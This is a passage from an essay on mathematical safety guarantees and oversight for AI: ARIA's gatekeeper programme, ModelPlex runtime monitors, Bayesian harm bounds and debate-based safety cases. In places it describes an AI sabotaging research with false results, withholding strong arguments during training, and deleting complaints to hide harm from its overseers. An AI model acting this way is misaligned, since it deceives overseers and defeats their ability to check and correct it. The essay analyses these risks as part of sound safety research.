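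Ammann largely accepts the point about scope. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to wide coverage.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that he was still frustrated. He didn't believe anyone could build over-approximations tight enough to be useful, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He approved of monitoring systems while they run, but said this would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He wanted to see a demonstration project.

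I think he is wrong about monitoring. An engineer can be certain of a theorem but doubt its assumption that the road is dry, and a monitor can check that assumption. His case on scope is stronger, and the replies didn't settle it. Another reader asked what share of valuable work the method would cover, and how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Ammann partly answers the question about psychology. If the verifier accepts an answer only when it is provably correct *and* provably the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it can pass on at most one bit of information, which leaves very little room for manipulation. But this doesn't work for a request such as "write to this supplier", which has millions of acceptable answers.

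### What the British programme now funds

The largest test of these ideas so far is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple started the programme and is now its technical advisor, and Ammann directs it.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks its outputs before they take effect. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have the same abilities. In *Safeguarded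 AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into open-source tools that groups of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. Its main applications are now in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. These include work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

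ARIA gives the pace of AI and the state of politics as its reasons for this change of direction. It doesn't cite any failure to model power grids, so the change isn't clearly a concession to Dickson, and we still don't know whether the approach works for complicated physical systems. Software is a sensible place to start because engineers designed the thing they are modelling. An earlier American programme put provably correct components into real machines, including a helicopter, and they withstood determined attempts to hack them. But even a model of software can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

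### Checking the model while the system runs

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, to illustrate the problem of connecting a model to the world. Renaming its bouncing-ball file "car" and proving the result doesn't make any car safer.

*ModelPlex*, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses a verified model to check the real system. The engineer first proves that, from any state that meets a starting condition, the model can reach only states that meet a safety condition. ModelPlex then uses the model to derive a formula that compares measurements taken before and after a step, and is true only if the model allows that step. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that when the formula is true,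 the proof also applies to the new state. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the central theorem about ModelPlex is that the system is safe whenever the formula is true of the current measurements and control choices.

Suppose a neural network is driving a delivery van at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry. The model assumes that the van can lose at least 5 metres per second of speed every second when it brakes, that it gains at most 2 when it accelerates, that its computer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and that the lorry stays still. A van at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs

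v²/(2b)

metres to stop, which is 400/10 = 40 here. If the van accelerates for the next 0.1 seconds, it will cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, and from that speed it needs 40.8 metres to stop. So at this speed the monitor lets the network do what it likes if the lorry is at least 43 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes. After every decision the van still has room to stop, so it never hits a lorry that stays still. The proof holds for any network, including one that always wants to accelerate.

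ModelPlex also checks the model's assumptions about the world. Suppose the lorry is actually rolling towards the van at 5 metres per second. The van is 100 metres away and holding its speed, so under the model the gap should shrink by 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, but the sensors show that it has shrunk by 2.5. The model doesn't allow this, so the monitor brakes at once. The van takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop, during which the lorry rolls 20 metres, leaving 37.5 metres between them. Without this check, the van would have braked only when the gap was down to 43 metres, and they would have collided, because the two vehicles together cover 60 metres while the van is stopping.

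The check can also come too late. Suppose the lorry is parked after all, but the road is wet and braking slows the van by only 4 metres per second every second. The van starts to brake 43 metres away. After 0.1 seconds its speed should be at most 19.5 metres per second, but it is 19.6, so the monitor detects that the model is wrong. By then the van needs 48 metres to stop and has only 41. It hits the lorry at about 7.5 metres per second. With a less accurate speed sensor, the monitor would take longer to detect the error.

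The theorem guarantees safety only while the check passes. Once the check fails, the van needs a fallback that works in conditions the model left out. The engineer could have the van test its brakes on each new stretch of road, while there is still plenty of room. Or she could assume the wet-road figure from the start and have the van keep 53 metres from the lorry, which is more than it needs in dry weather.

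### When stopping isn't safe

Braking is a good fallback for a van because it nearly always reduces the danger and a short formula shows when it will work, but the rolling lorry would still reach the stopped van 7.5 seconds later. The engineer of a general AI system may not have a safe fallback action or a formula that shows when one will work.

A program that balances a power grid can't safely just stop, because that might cause a blackout. If a company's payment program stops, its staff don't get their wages. A backup system could take over, but it would have to cope with whatever situation the main system had created. If an AI has been rewriting a company's software for a month, a backup that is simple enough to verify may not be able to run the rewritten software.

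A monitor is also limited to what it can measure. The van's model includes the distance to the lorry, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a misleading email has deceived an employee. Many digital actions also can't be undone. The van gets closer to the lorry by 2 metres at a time, so braking still works for many steps, whereas an agent can cause irreversible harm in one step by sending a secret document to the wrong person.

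Ammann answers that engineers can verify that the main system will stay in the region where a backup can take over for the next couple of steps, and switch to the backup if the system is about to leave that region. They needn't verify that the main system is safe at all times. This is a good design if such a region exists, and engineers can sometimes create one. For example, if the bank holds every payment for 24 hours, cancelling everything works as a backup for a day. The company would have to accept slower payments, and the delay wouldn't help against a fraud that takes a week to discover.

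### Allowing for every plausible theory

ModelPlex compares one model with reality, so the engineer still needs a model that is nearly right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) keep many models, which they call theories, and limit the harm under whichever one is true.

They ask the reader to imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the others can outvote the member who correctly foresees a disaster. It is safer to go by the most alarming forecast, which can't be lower than the correct one. Since some theories fit the data better than others, Bengio and colleagues ignore those that have become implausible. The bound is then

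P(harm, under the true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm) under any theory that is still plausible.

In a simple version of the argument, each theory starts with a prior probability, which the engineer updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. She can drop any theory whose probability falls below δ times its prior, and the chance that she ever drops the true theory is at most δ. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result, because the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average.

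Suppose the payment program has two theories about invoices from new suppliers: under theory A, 1% are fraudulent, and under theory B, 20% are. Each theory starts with a probability of 50% and δ is 5%, so a theory stays on the list until its probability falls below 2.5%. Clerks investigate each invoice by hand and find no fraud.

| Honest invoices so far | Probability of theory B | Average forecast of fraud | Bound from plausible theories |
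|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 17 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 18 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1% |

If the company accepts a 5% risk of fraud per invoice, a guardrail that used the average would approve payments after ten invoices, while the cautious guardrail approves them only after eighteen. The final bound is lower than the average because it no longer allows for B, and there is up to a 5% chance that excluding B is a mistake. With a smaller δ, the company would be surer of the bound but would have to wait longer.

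Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of probability and forecast harm, and uses that theory's forecast. In this example, the guardrail switches from B to A after fifteen honest invoices. The theorem guarantees that the forecast is at least the true risk with enough data, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

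Every version requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, which is the realizability assumption. Suppose a swindler sends eighteen honest invoices to win the company's trust and then a false one. Neither A nor B describes this strategy, and the guardrail approves the false invoice with a bound of 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities settle on the theories closest to it. But those theories are closest at predicting the data as a whole, and may still badly underestimate a rare harm.

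*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay online by July 2026, argues that this makes the guarantee nearly circular. To enforce the condition, an engineer has to show that some theory on the list describes the world well enough to predict harm. For a system that works in many unfamiliar situations, this amounts to showing that its world model is adequate, which is most of the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

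The objection is too strong for narrow systems, where the bound applies as long as the engineer knows that either A or B is true, even if she doesn't know which. It is hard to answer for open-ended systems. She might try to meet the condition by adding more theories, including "the next invoice will be the first fraudulent one" for every position in the sequence. But a run of honest invoices never counts against the theory about the next one, so that theory stays on the list and the guardrail blocks every payment. As with credal sets, she has to rule some possibilities out, and the guarantee depends on her being right.

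There are other gaps between this theorem and a working guardrail. A real system would have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. The agent might also learn to interfere with the record of harm. If it deletes suppliers' complaints before the clerks see them, the data will show no harm.

### A theorem as one premise in a safety case

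No single theorem covers all of this, so engineers need a way to combine proofs with other evidence. In aviation and nuclear power, they often use a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute has outlined safety cases for AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the first detailed outline that relies mainly on theory about training instead of test results.

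In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent that is slightly better than people at AI research, but the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Since people can't easily judge its work, the company trains it by *debate*. One AI argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a human judge decides which AI to reward. The company hopes that honesty is the best strategy for both.

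Theorists had already shown that ideal debaters, with unlimited computing power and perfect play, can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer even on problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Real debaters have limits, so one of them can win, or at least avoid losing, with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues rely on newer rules, in which one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They believe these rules make obfuscation a losing strategy.

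Their safety case has four claims.

| Claim | What mathematics can supply | What needs experiment, inspection or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to an equilibrium, in which neither debater would gain by changing strategy | No proof for a trained network | That the debaters haven't avoided winning strategies |
| Near equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | A bound for debaters with realistic limits, if the rules work as hoped | That human judges reward correct answers reliably enough |
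| In use, the error rate stays below a limit ε | A regret bound for a system that keeps training | That the company keeps training it, with accurate rewards |
| At error rate ε, nothing unacceptable happens | Very little | That the system can't reach anything important, and that the research can absorb its mistakes |

The claim about equilibrium is the hardest to support. A model might deliberately avoid a strong argument during training to keep training from reinforcing it, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't avoiding strong arguments. In experiments on the method as a whole, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when debaters and judges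 had much the same information.

The regret bound shows how the claims depend on each other. If the company retrains the system after every k decisions, and a single decision can lose at most ρ, then over T decisions the system loses at most on the order of

ρ × k × √T

compared with an honest one. Suppose a bad decision wastes at most an hour of work and the company retrains after every ten. Over a million decisions, the bound is about 10,000 hours, ignoring a constant factor, or 1% of what the system could have wasted. But if one decision could leak the company's models to a criminal, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless.

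Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict what the system can do. One copy answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre, which gives this system a fallback that most general AI systems lack.

An engineer can use a breakdown like this to decide where to work next. Suppose she thinks the four claims are 70%, 99%, 90% and 95% likely to be true, and treats them as independent. The whole argument then holds with probability 59%. Proving the 99% claim would raise this by less than one percentage point, while a reliable way to show that the debaters weren't holding back, which is the 70% claim, could raise it to about 85%.

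She can also add a separate argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on evidence from the network's internals. Buhl and colleagues hope to combine imperfect arguments into a decent case, although they don't think their own sketch can yet support a strong one. A second argument adds little if it shares a weak point with the first, such as the assumption that the data centre is secure.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research for using the term "safety case" without following much of the established practice. Safety cases for AI tend to justify a finished system just before its release. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. For the payment program, that would mean listing the ways the company could lose money before choosing a theorem to prove, and reviewing the list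 whenever the bank changed its software.
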